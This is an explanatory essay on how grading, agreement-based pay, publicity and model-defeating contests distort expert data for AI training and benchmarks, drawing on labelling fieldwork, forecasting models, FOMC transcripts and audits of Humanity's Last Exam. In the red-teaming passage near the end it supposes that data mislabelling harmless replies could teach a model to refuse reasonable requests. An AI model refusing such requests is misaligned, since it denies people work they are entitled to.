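Other hospitals have found smaller but still large gaps. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, matched 3,047 pairs of open and secret observations. Staff complied 78 per cent of the time when observed openly and 55 per cent when observed secretly, and the gap was wider for nurses than for physicians. In a Brazilian intensive care unit, *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports rates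 of 64.7 per cent with a human observer and 40.3 per cent without one. Staff also help one another, as when a nurse got up to warn colleagues on their rounds that the auditors had come, according to an infection-control worker quoted in *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs*.

The staff already knew what they should do, and being watched made them do it more. A developer that wants demonstrations of good practice, not typical practice, might welcome this effect, but it applies only to what the assessor can see. A reviewer can see a finished memo, its citations and perhaps how long it took, but usually not whether the contributor read the cited cases. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists ease of compliance among the factors that influence the Hawthorne effect, and adding a citation is much easier than reading the case.

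Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020) found in *Out of sight, out of mind* that the effect on hospital wards also lasted only a limited time and varied with the auditor's location. But contributors to AI data can't see the auditor leave, so if a reviewer might open any item, the pressure to look thorough probably lasts as long as the project.

Recordings of the same trainees doing the same task with and without a grade at stake would be better evidence. In the JIGSAWS dataset (Gao and colleagues, 2014), eight surgeons of different skill levels repeated three basic tasks on a surgical robot, and an expert scored their performance. But it has no ungraded version for comparison, and no published dataset from surgery, flight training or driving tests appears to measure the effect of assessment directly. Learner drivers often turn their heads conspicuously toward the mirror so that the examiner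 will notice. A model trained on driving tests might well learn to do the same, but that is a guess.

### How data companies grade contributors

Clients often start assessing contributors before the paid work begins. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of how people label interview excerpts with AI assistance, recruited only workers whose previous clients had approved at least 95 per cent of their submissions. It then gave them four test questions, chosen from examples on which earlier labellers had agreed very closely. Such questions are a sensible way to check whether people understand the task, but a poor test of their judgment on contested cases. The approval requirement also gives workers good reason to avoid answers that clients on other projects might dislike, because more than one rejection in twenty would disqualify them.

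Once the work begins, contributors often don't know what the assessor wants. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of Alphabet workers (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. Half said the metrics for staying in good standing were somewhat unclear, and another 36 per cent said they were very unclear. More than half of those with target times said the targets were often too short for accurate work. Thirty-one per cent had been suspended, usually without pay. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be over-represented, but the interviews show how the grading works in practice.

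A worker in Texas had to rate AI answers with 97 per cent accuracy, using guidance that didn't cover many of them. A business expert on Outlier said that a reviewer with no business expertise had marked their answer down. Workers could appeal, but managers preferred to tell them to bring up their average by submitting more good work. The easiest response for that expert would be to avoid giving similar answers again, even if they were right.

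Time limits make this worse. One worker who checked YouTube videos for rule violations might get five minutes of paid time for a three-hour video. People in that position will presumably do whatever part of the job a reviewer is most likely to check.

### Working out what the client wants

When the standard is unclear, contributors try to infer it. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) observed image labellers at a company in Argentina and another in Bulgaria, and conducted 24 interviews with labellers, managers and engineers. People at both companies defined quality, more or less, as doing what the client expects.

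A potential client asked the Argentine team to count the vehicles in video footage of a petrol station and, unusually, let the team choose the categories to sort them into. The team had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a separate category. Several members worried about not knowing what the client expected. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said the analyst responsible for quality.

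A reviewer on the same team recalled an earlier project in which she had been entirely sure of her labels until the client corrected them. She concluded that she had been wrong all along. The correction had changed her real judgment as well as her stated one, so asking her again in private would not have revealed any disagreement. Most of the labellers Miceli and colleagues met did not feel that anyone was imposing categories on them, and many found the labels self-evident.

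Other workers disagree with the client but keep quiet. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) used 55 interviews and 210 instruction documents to study three platforms with workers in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. A worker they call Gonzalo had trouble with a task on hateful posts. He said the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, that a Latino would read it differently, and that the client would mark any other interpretation as wrong.

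Clients often state the penalties in their instructions. In one document, the client told workers, "We value your individual opinion and review each result," but warned that anyone giving low-quality responses would be banned and not paid. Workers in Venezuela earned about $20 a week on average from the platforms, when the minimum wage there was about $1 a month, so few could afford to risk losing that income by giving an opinion the client might reject.

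*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) similarly found that for most people labelling misogynistic tweets, the money they could earn by matching the client's expectations outweighed their own values. Research on accountability also finds that people tend to move toward an audience's views when they know what those views are.

Some of this deference is reasonable. A client can decide to count SUVs as cars, and a labeller who insists otherwise doesn't improve the data. It makes much less sense for a company to hire a cardiologist and get back a guess at what the company thinks. Most of this fieldwork also concerns poorly paid labelling from before ChatGPT, and a lawyer with a practice to return to can presumably disagree more freely. But an expert who doesn't know who the client is has only the reviewers' marks as a guide to what the client wants.

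### Why the majority answer pays

The platforms that Miceli and Posada studied use self-consistency checks and gold questions. They also compare each worker's answers with other workers' and treat the most common answer as correct. Many of the workers' online groups circulate guides to help members match the majority's answers.

This comparison can make it costly to be honest. Suppose the paediatrician is now comparing two replies to the worried parent. Reply A is long and cautious, and reply B is short. She prefers B, but she has seen many such comparisons and expects 65 per cent of the other contributors to choose A. The platform pays a $10 bonus to anyone who agrees with the majority of five others. If the five choose independently, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least three of them pick A. Her expected bonus is therefore

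- $7.65 if she reports A
- $2.35 if she reports B.

She loses $5.30 on this one comparison by answering honestly. If she had no idea what other people would choose, or thought her own view was typical, she would have no reason to misreport. The scheme most penalizes honest experts who know that their opinion is unusual.

Removing people for low agreement has a similar effect. Suppose that every pair in a project divides honest contributors 65 to 35. An honest contributor will, on average, agree with the majority of five others on 58 per cent of pairs, while someone who always guesses the popular answer correctly will agree on 76 per cent. If the platform removes everyone who scores below 70 per cent, it will tend to lose the honest contributors and keep the ones who guess.

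The distortion also reinforces itself. If half of the people who prefer B report A instead, A's recorded share rises from 65 to 82.5 per cent, and its lead over B in the Bradley-Terry formula grows from about 0.6 points to nearly 1.6. The chance that a majority of five others will pick A is then 96 per cent, so the next contributor who honestly reports B gives up about $9.20. Unlike coin-flipping, conformity exaggerates the majority's preference. It also raises agreement between contributors, which many companies treat as a sign of quality.

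High agreement can therefore be misleading. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that tight deadlines may also inflate agreement, because people fall back on superficial judgments. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), which concerns volunteers who moderate online content, cites several studies finding that rewards for matching the eventual consensus encourage people to conform. It draws a common lesson from research on crowdsourcing, which is to judge contributors against targets they don't determine themselves. Some payment formulas are also designed to correct for the advantage of giving the popular answer.

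### What assessment keeps out

A company that stopped assessing contributors would probably get worse data. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that paying people does not guarantee good data. Remote work that pays well will also attract applicants who can't do it or don't intend to try.

Even a short test can remove most applicants who answer at random. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants do so, and the other 800 are competent and get 95 per cent of clear-cut questions right. The company sets ten questions with two options each and accepts anyone who gets at least nine right. About two of the random applicants will pass, along with about 730 of the competent ones. The share of random answerers falls from 20 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, but the company also turns away about 70 competent people.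 If the questions have right answers, such as the correct dose of a drug, the test doesn't encourage conformity, because applicants pass by knowing the answers, whatever they think the reviewer would prefer.

Review during the project can also help when contributors need to apply the same definition. A worker on one of the Venezuelan platforms told Miceli and Posada about a training course that explained why self-driving cars need consistent labels. If someone labels a police car as an ordinary car, the self-driving car may learn to treat it as one. The founder of the Bulgarian company said that bad labels usually came from different interpretations of a task, not from laziness, and brought workers together to settle the differences. Engineers who had bought data from both platforms and companies with managed teams told Miceli and Posada that the companies cost more but did better work. They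 attributed the better work to stable teams and direct contact with project managers.

Testing workers' expertise is useful only if the company then gives them work in their field. A scientist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had recruited experts in particular areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as everyone else. Google's raters could once skip answers that required expertise they lacked, but the two groups report that in late 2024 Google began encouraging raters to rate the parts they understood.

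## Experts who judge in front of their peers

Experts whose colleagues can see their work have reputations to protect, which can distort their judgment. They may move toward the consensus to look competent, or away from it to look original. Economists have studied both distortions among professional forecasters, who publish predictions under their own names and later learn how accurate they were. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) built a model of each in *The strategy of professional forecasting*.

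### Playing safe to look well informed

Suppose that public information suggests the economy will grow by 2 per cent next year, while one forecaster's own research points to 6 per cent. She trusts the two equally, so her honest forecast is 4 per cent. In general, the honest forecast is

h = [τ/(τ + ν)] × s + [ν/(τ + ν)] × μ

where μ is the public expectation, s is the figure her research points to, and ν and τ are the precision of each (one divided by the variance of its error).

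Her clients want to know how good her research is. At the end of the year, they compare actual growth with the figure they think her research pointed to. If they assume she is honest, they will infer from a forecast of 4 that her research pointed to 6. But she expects growth of about 4, so she expects that research to look two points off. She would seem better informed if clients believed her research had pointed to 4, and an honest forecaster with that research would publish 3. So she publishes 3, although she thinks growth will probably be higher.

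Shading her forecast works only while clients take it at face value. If they learn to correct for the shading, she has a reason to shade further, and Ottaviani and Sørensen show that there is no stable outcome in which forecasts reveal everything the forecaster knows. In their simplest informative case, she reveals only whether her research came out above or below the public expectation. If both sources have a typical error of two points, clients should read "above" as a forecast of about 3.1 per cent and "below" as 0.9 per cent. Those figures are right on average, but a forecaster whose research pointed to 2.5 sends the same message as one whose research pointed to 6.

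Forecasters are tempted to shade their reports only when there is a shared expectation to move toward. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this kind of model in the laboratory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. They found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but they also found two patterns that standard theory doesn't predict. Shading also depends on the forecaster not knowing how good she is. Skilled forecasters have better research and rightly let it move them further from the public expectation, so a forecaster who is sure of her skill may exaggerate her distance from that expectation to show her skill.

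### Standing out to win

In the second model, many forecasters compete and the closest one wins a prize. The *Wall Street Journal*'s forecasting survey works roughly like this, with a write-up for the winner. A forecast of 4 still has the best chance of being right. But the other forecasters also give weight to the public expectation, so they crowd around 2, and a forecaster who moves a little further out gives up very little accuracy and shares the prize with fewer people if she's right. When everyone reasons this way, the weight each puts on their own research is

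C = [√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ] / 2ν

With equal precisions, C is about 0.62, compared with 0.5 for an honest forecast, so our forecaster publishes about 4.5.

Exaggeration probably does less harm to a data set than playing safe. A reader who knows the rule can work back from a forecast of 4.5 to the 6 in the forecaster's research, but can't recover that detail from a forecaster who reveals only "above" or "below". Exaggeration can even make the average forecast more accurate. If growth turns out to be 6 per cent, a very large number of honest forecasts would average 4, because each gives half weight to the same public expectation. The contest forecasts would average 4.5, which is closer, even though each forecaster is less accurate than they could be.

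Under the contest model but not the other, high forecasts turn out too high on average and low ones too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies of actual forecasts in which this pattern was strong. Many forecasters presumably feel both pressures, and *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines them with outright bias in a single model.

### Boldness over a career

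If people play it safe because they don't know how good they are, they should become bolder as they find out. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Lamont (2002), who found that older economic forecasters tend to deviate more from the consensus, and a similar finding that mutual fund managers invest more boldly with age. Stock analysts with less than three years' experience also stay closer to the consensus than more experienced analysts do.

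Theory doesn't settle the matter, however. Prendergast and Stole (1996) predicted that younger managers would be bold and older ones cautious when they make repeated decisions about a situation that doesn't change. Older forecasters may also differ from younger ones in more than self-knowledge. An established forecaster may have loyal clients who will forgive a miss, and bold forecasters who missed badly at thirty may have left the profession. Boldness doesn't imply accuracy either, since older stock analysts are less accurate, which one study attributes to their publishing earlier.

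### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

Better evidence comes from a case where the same experts gained a larger audience. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, has 19 members: the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. Staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that the archives held typed transcripts. The Fed quickly agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, and soon extended the policy to future meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

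*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses the transcripts to compare discussions before and after the disclosure. At each meeting between 1989 and 1997, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the other members gave their views. Members voiced disagreement less often after 1993, even after accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts.

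They also looked at formal votes, which the Fed already published. If publishing the transcripts caused the change, voting should have stayed the same, and it did. Members also became less likely to object aloud and then vote in favour.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates the size of the effect from 5,570 recommendations made at 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the disclosure, governors disagreed with the chair's proposal 29 per cent of the time. The disclosure cut that rate by about 10 percentage points, and the rate for regional presidents by about 4.

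The members' colleagues could hear them both before and after 1993, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding outsiders, such as future employers, journalists and politicians, to an audience of peers. Members may already have been holding back in front of one another, and the transcripts can't show how much.

### More preparation and less argument

Being watched can also make people work harder, as it did with the hospital staff in the previous section. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both effects in the same transcripts. Using software that sorts words into topics, they studied two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present their reading of the economy, which they have spent weeks preparing. In the second, they respond to Greenspan's proposal, mostly without preparation.

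In the second part, the average member spoke about 30 per cent more words after 1993 but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. That looks like a shift from conversation to prepared speeches. But the Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts around then, which may have removed some short interruptions, and the economy had changed too. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared veterans with newer members at the same meetings, who in theory have more reputation left to make. The figures below show how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the pre-1993 average.

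| Part of the meeting | Measure | Extra change among newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the economy | Numbers cited | +48% |
| Reading of the economy | Time spent on data | +24% |
| Response to the proposal | Statements made | −34% |
| Response to the proposal | Questions asked | −52% |
| Response to the proposal | Estimated chance of not dissenting | +3.5% |

Newcomers also brought a wider range of topics to the first part and a narrower range to the second, so they seem to have prepared more and then argued less. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a made-up disclosure date in 1990, and none of the differences in the table was statistically significant. But the difference in numbers cited during the reading of the economy was about as large as with the real date. They attributed that to noise, though it makes the first row of the table less convincing.

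The evidence on dissent also has weaknesses. The estimate in the last row of the table is based on the topics each member talked about, and it showed no significant change for the committee as a whole. When Hansen and colleagues instead used Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded record of disagreement, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not significant.

To compare the gain from preparation with the loss from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured influence by how much the topics one member raised came up later in other members' remarks. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan. They conclude that the gain was at least as large as the loss, but they don't claim that monetary policy improved. One weakness of the measure is that a newcomer who had only become better at guessing what Greenspan would talk about next would also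 score well.

Iaryczower and colleagues also support disclosure, for a different reason. They estimate that it made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, though it did worse than secrecy in booms. Some members habitually favour higher or lower rates, and they hid that leaning when outsiders were watching, to look competent and unbiased. This generally outweighed the distortions. Nobody can directly observe which recommendations were right, so the conclusion depends on a statistical model that infers which were right from the members' own recommendations and from economic forecasts.

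Both accounts suggest that publicity helps with some parts of a judgment and hurts others. At the Bank of England, rate-setters now debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. The Bank publishes transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. Hansen and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to encourage preparation without encouraging conformity.

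### Panels that talk before they label

All of these measurements come from economics and apply to AI data only by analogy. The analogy is poor for much of the work described so far, because a contractor who works alone from home and barely knows the other contractors has little reputation among them to protect. The analogy is much closer when experts know one another and can see who said what.

Suppose a developer asks five cardiologists to agree on which of two answers gives better advice about chest pain. Working alone, each would pick the better answer 70 per cent of the time, and their errors would be independent. If they voted without discussion, the majority would be right 84 per cent of the time. Now suppose they discuss the case first, and two junior members go along with whichever colleague speaks first. That speaker always has a majority, so the panel is right only 70 per cent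 of the time, the same as one cardiologist working alone.

The records would look better, though, because the share of verdicts that were unanimous would rise from 17 to 37 per cent. But the share of those unanimous verdicts that were wrong would also rise, from about one in 70 to one in 14. A developer who gives extra weight to unanimous items would therefore give it to more items, even though unanimity had become a less reliable sign that a verdict was right.

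The best reason to hold a discussion, which this example leaves out, is that someone may have noticed a fact the others missed. If a colleague points out that an answer recommends a drug the patient can't take, an expert who changes their mind is showing good judgment. But a label recorded after the discussion looks the same whether the expert was persuaded or merely gave way. A developer could ask each expert for a written judgment before the discussion and another afterwards, with the reason for any change. The first judgment would probably show the benefit of preparation that Hansen and colleagues found, particularly if the experts expected to defend it.

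Forecasters also eventually see the actual growth figures, which can prove an unpopular forecast right. Most panels have no such check, and two careful cardiologists may never settle which answer is better. If no outcome can vindicate a dissenter, their reputation depends on what the other experts think, so the pull toward the consensus may well be stronger than it is for forecasters. Seniority may also offer less protection, because a surgeon with thirty years' experience may know how skilled they are at surgery without knowing how well they grade chatbots.

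### Signed reviews

Experts whose names appear on their reviews might conform more or criticise more, depending on who reads the reviews and what those readers reward. A new reviewer who wants colleagues to consider them sound might give most answers a four out of five and criticise only what others have already criticised. A well-known specialist who wants to seem more discerning than their peers might mark a decent answer down for a flaw that wouldn't matter to patients. The forecasting models suggest that the information the first reviewer withholds can't be recovered, but that a developer with enough of the second reviewer's reviews could partly correct for the exaggeration.

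Correction is harder with preference comparisons. A choice between two answers is already as coarse as the forecaster's "above" or "below", so an expert who leans toward originality picks the other answer instead of exaggerating their view, and the label doesn't show that the choice was close.

The FOMC's members were already at the top of their profession, yet they changed their behaviour because of transcripts that nobody outside the Fed would read for five years. This suggests that neither eminence nor a long delay prevents the effect. A developer that plans to name its experts in a published data set should probably expect some effect while they are still writing. It could measure the effect by telling a random half of them that their names will appear, or avoid it by collecting the work anonymously, which has its own drawbacks.

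### Answers written for votes and badges

Developers also train models on answers from public question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another. Readers vote answers up or down, and the site awards points and badges. When a developer uses a popular answer as a demonstration, the model learns to imitate text that someone wrote partly to win votes.

The setting resembles Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, since several people answer the same question and most of the credit goes to the best-liked answer. A fifth answer that repeats the first four will earn little, even if it is what its author really thinks. The author has a reason to propose an unusual method or make a bolder claim. (Prizes for questions that defeat a model create a similar pressure to be unusual.)

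But readers' votes decide which answer wins on these sites, whereas the contest model assumes that the winner is determined by the truth. Votes may track the truth closely for a programming question, because the person who asked can run the code and see whether it works. For a question about back pain or a tenancy dispute, most voters can't check the answer, and they probably reward whatever sounds confident and fits what they already believe. An author who wants votes on such questions would do best to agree with popular opinion and stand out through style, with a vivid anecdote or a tone of complete certainty.

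Averaging helped with the exaggerated forecasts because they could be combined into one number. It can't fix demonstrations in the same way, because a model trained on a thousand answers learns how people write them, including how certain they sound. Keeping only the answers with the most votes would select for whatever won those votes, so a developer would do better to choose programming answers by running the code and to have a doctor or lawyer check the others without seeing the vote count.

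## Prizes for questions that defeat the model

Some projects that collect expert questions first test each one on AI models and reject it if the models answer correctly. The best-documented example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. HLE is used to measure models, not train them, but it is relevant here because companies buy training data on similar terms and several groups have checked HLE's answers closely.

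### The rules of the contest

The organisers asked for questions in September 2024. Each contributor wrote a question, a short answer that a computer could mark (the key) and a rationale for the answer. Several leading models then tried the question, and if they got it right, the organisers rejected it. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers' article in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Human reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates. The first public release had 3,000 questions, according to Scale AI, and the organisers later cut it to 2,500.

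The Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in all. It also offered co-authorship of the resulting paper to anyone with an accepted question, and said, "The more questions accepted, the higher your name will appear." The prize money averages about $38 for each of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers. Authorship was probably worth more to many academics, who have reputations to build.

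The organisers tried to prevent bad questions by telling contributors to avoid trick questions and ambiguity, attaching a name and institution to each submission, and saying that prizes could depend on quality. In the first round, people with graduate degrees reviewed each question one to three times. But according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to verify a rationale fully if that would take more than five minutes. On the hardest questions, they would often have had to trust that the writer's answer was correct.

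### How the filter concentrates errors

Rejecting questions when a model's answer matches the answer key raises the share of questions with wrong keys, even if every contributor is honest. If the key is wrong, a model's correct answer won't match it, so the question looks difficult and stays in the dataset.

Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5 per cent of them have wrong keys. The models match the key on 80 per cent of the sound questions and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. Of the 950 sound questions, 190 survive. Of the 50 wrong ones, 49 survive. So about 20 per cent of the survivors are wrong, four times the original share. In general,

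odds of a wrong key after the filter = odds before × (1 − b)/(1 − a)

where a is the chance that the models match a sound key and b is the chance that they match a wrong one. Here the filter multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.20, or 4.9.

The problem gets worse as models improve. If the models could answer 95 per cent of the sound questions, only about 48 sound questions would survive, alongside the same 49 with wrong keys. Half of the surviving questions would then have wrong keys, even though the contributors were no less careful than before.

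Human review can undo this, but to get back to 5 per cent in the first example, reviewers would have to catch about four in five of the wrong answer keys without rejecting any sound questions. That seems a lot to expect from a five-minute check of a question designed to be hard for experts.

### What the audits found

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, audited HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that the lab used human experts and its own AI tools. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7 per cent of the questions.

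One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element. Scientists have made only a handful of atoms of it. FutureHouse pointed out that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists think it is too reactive to count as noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases don't include it. A model that gave the ordinary answer, radon, would have been marked wrong, so the question would have looked difficult.

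The organisers then ran their own checks. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the answers to 15.4 per cent of the public set and to about 18 per cent of a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. The second figure rises to 25 per cent if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. They say this rule is close to FutureHouse's method, and that experts often disagree about complex health questions.

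Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale, several models attempted the question eight times, and an internal team decided whether to keep it. The team kept 668 questions unchanged. Two separate teams of experts then proposed corrections to questions that looked fixable, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain, for instance because experts still disagreed or because a decision needed more specialised knowledge.

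| Check | Questions | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Literature contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole public set | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagrees | 25% |
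| Zhai and colleagues | Whole public set | Revised or still uncertain | 73% |

The last figure doesn't mean that 73 per cent of the answers were wrong. Some revisions corrected only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score, and others fixed notation. An uncertain answer may also be right. In engineering and the humanities, Zhai and colleagues couldn't tell whether most of the answers they did not confirm at first were right. In mathematics and biology they usually could, and they often found a mistake.

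Model scores give a better idea of how many errors mattered. On text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14 to 52 per cent. On the full text-only set, it rose from 33 to 43 per cent. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions must make up about a quarter of the set for a 38-point gain on them to raise the overall score by 10 points. The other models' results imply a similar share. This share is higher than the organisers' 15.4 per cent, but it includes questions where only the wording needed fixing.

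The errors had made all seven models in the published comparison look weaker, but correcting the errors did not change the models' ranking. The size of the gains warrants some caution because Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes one of the models, and they used AI models to suggest some of the corrections. People made the final decisions, but the new answer keys may still lean toward answers that models tend to give.

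A question can easily seem hard because its answer key is wrong, as one correction shows. The question was about a technique for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. Models had to answer how often the second model should accept the draft if the two are identical. The answer in the original key was slightly less than always, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. In theory the answer is always, so a model that gave the theoretical answer would have been marked wrong.

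### What the audits leave open about motive

FutureHouse believes the contest's incentives led to "gotcha" questions so convoluted that they confused even their writers and reviewers. That may be true of some questions, but an error rate of 15 or even 29 per cent doesn't show that anyone cut corners. In the worked example, honest contributors made mistakes in 5 per cent of their submissions, but 20 per cent of the questions that passed the filter had errors. To separate the effect of the incentives from that of the filter, the organisers would have needed a second group of experts who faced the same filter but were offered no prizes or authorship.

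There are still good reasons to think the rewards mattered. In the worked example, a question that defeats the models has a one-in-five chance of having a wrong answer key, so its writer ought to check the key again. But checking takes time and can only lose them the question. A writer whose question fails the filter also has a reason to revise it until the models get it wrong. The organisers encouraged some revision when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, suggesting changes such as altering the number of answer choices. That is a sensible way to stop lucky guesses, but writers can also use such changes to make a question more confusing.

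The contest could also influence which questions people wrote without making any answer key wrong. In *Some Notes on Humanity's Last Exam*, a contributor called sweenesm describes choosing a topic on which the literature had contained false ideas that researchers later corrected. The organisers didn't accept the question, and sweenesm doesn't know why. Such a question can be sound, yet an auditor who found only the older papers would count its answer as contradicted. This is one reason to expect an audit based on published evidence to flag more questions than an expert panel would.

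### Training data bought on the same condition

A wrong answer key makes a model's test score misleading, and it can teach the model the wrong answer if the question is used for training. Some companies buy training data that models have failed on. Outlier's *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, a recruitment page from 2025, offered experts up to $318 for a "qualified" problem and solution that current models couldn't solve. The problems were for HLE, but the page told applicants that they would use their expertise to "train frontier AI models". Experts had to defeat the models to be paid, but pay also depended on quality and accuracy, and other experts reviewed the solutions. One computer scientist on the page described the work as needing "to make the models generate wrong answers".

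This work has become harder to do honestly. In The Information's *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, a linguistics expert who helped train OpenAI's models said he used to find three or four tasks a week that its o3 model couldn't do. With GPT-5, released in 2025, he found one or two. The article doesn't say whether his pay depended on finding them. If he had been paid for each one at Outlier's top rate, his weekly income would have fallen from about $1,100 to about $480, and he would have been more tempted to submit a doubtful question.

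Researchers call this method adversarial data collection. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes a process in which workers try to write examples that people can answer but the model can't, and see the model's answers as they write. Researchers may then retrain the model on those examples and send it back to the workers, who have to find harder ones.

Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, works in a similar way. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 project that used the method to train systems to recognise offensive language. After several rounds, people found those systems harder to fool than ones trained on ordinary data. But if red-teamers' pay depends on success, those who haven't found a real failure have a reason to report borderline replies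 as harmful. A harmless reply reported as harmful is the equivalent of a wrong key, and a model trained on enough of them could learn to refuse reasonable requests.

Kaushik and colleagues also ran an experiment that nearly separates the effect of the filter from that of the motive. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either in the ordinary way or while trying to fool a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions. Workers in the second group earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. The researchers then trained three models on equally large sets of questions and tested them on an existing set of ordinary questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the key when the model to fool was BERT, an early language model.

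| Questions used for training | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in the ordinary way | 48.6 | 51.0 | 55.7 |
| Random sample from workers paid to fool BERT | 46.4 | 50.6 | 52.6 |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 34.5 | 41.4 | 41.0 |

In this experiment, models trained on questions that workers wrote to fool the model scored at most about three points lower than models trained on ordinary questions. Keeping only the questions that succeeded did far more harm, lowering scores by another 9 to 12 points.

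RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher on other tests made to fool models when it was trained on the successful questions instead of ordinary ones. But on 12 varied outside datasets, training on questions meant to fool a model usually made performance worse. These models are tiny by current standards, and 15 cents is a weak incentive compared with authorship or $318. The experiment also measured how useful the questions were, not how many had wrong answer keys, and sound questions can be poor training data if they are all unusual in the same way. For example, Kaushik and colleagues noticed that workers trying to fool a model wrote more questions requiring numerical reasoning.

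The definition of failure also left a loophole. A model's answer counted as wrong if its word overlap with the worker's answer was below 40 per cent on a standard measure. If a worker highlighted "early in spring of 1912" and the model replied "1912", the overlap would be 33 per cent, and the worker would earn the bonus for a question the model had arguably answered correctly.

### Paying for difficulty and correctness separately

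A developer could reduce these problems by paying separately for a question that models fail and for an answer key that an independent expert confirms. If each payment is $100, a hard question with a correct key earns $200, and an easy one with a correct key earns $100. But a question with a wrong key also earns $100, because the models fail it, so a careless writer earns as much as an honest writer whose question turned out to be easy.

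It would be better to pay for difficulty only after someone has confirmed the answer key. The question with the wrong key then earns nothing, while the easy but sound question still earns $100. That $100 is worth keeping, because a writer who gets nothing for two hours of honest work has a strong reason to spend five more minutes making the question confusing. *Models in the Loop* (2021) uses a similar rule to measure productivity, counting a question as having fooled the model only once it has been validated. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions and threw out a writer's work if at least 20 per cent of the checked questions were faulty, so a writer with a 15 per cent error rate could have passed.

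The expert who confirms the key should solve the question without seeing it, since a plausible rationale can persuade a hurried reviewer. Of the 239 questions that survived the filter, 49 have wrong keys. Suppose an independent expert reaches the writer's answer on 70 per cent of the sound questions and 2 per cent of the wrong ones, and a second expert, with the same rates, tries every question on which the first disagreed with the key. If the developer accepts each question on which either expert matches the key, it keeps about 173 sound questions and two wrong ones, an error rate of about 1 per cent.

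This takes 344 attempts. At $200 per attempt, confirmation costs about $390 per accepted question, nearly twice HLE's prize money per public question. It also loses 17 sound questions, probably among the hardest. For training data, that seems acceptable. The loss matters more for a test of the limits of expert knowledge, because only a few people in the world may be able to answer some of its best questions.

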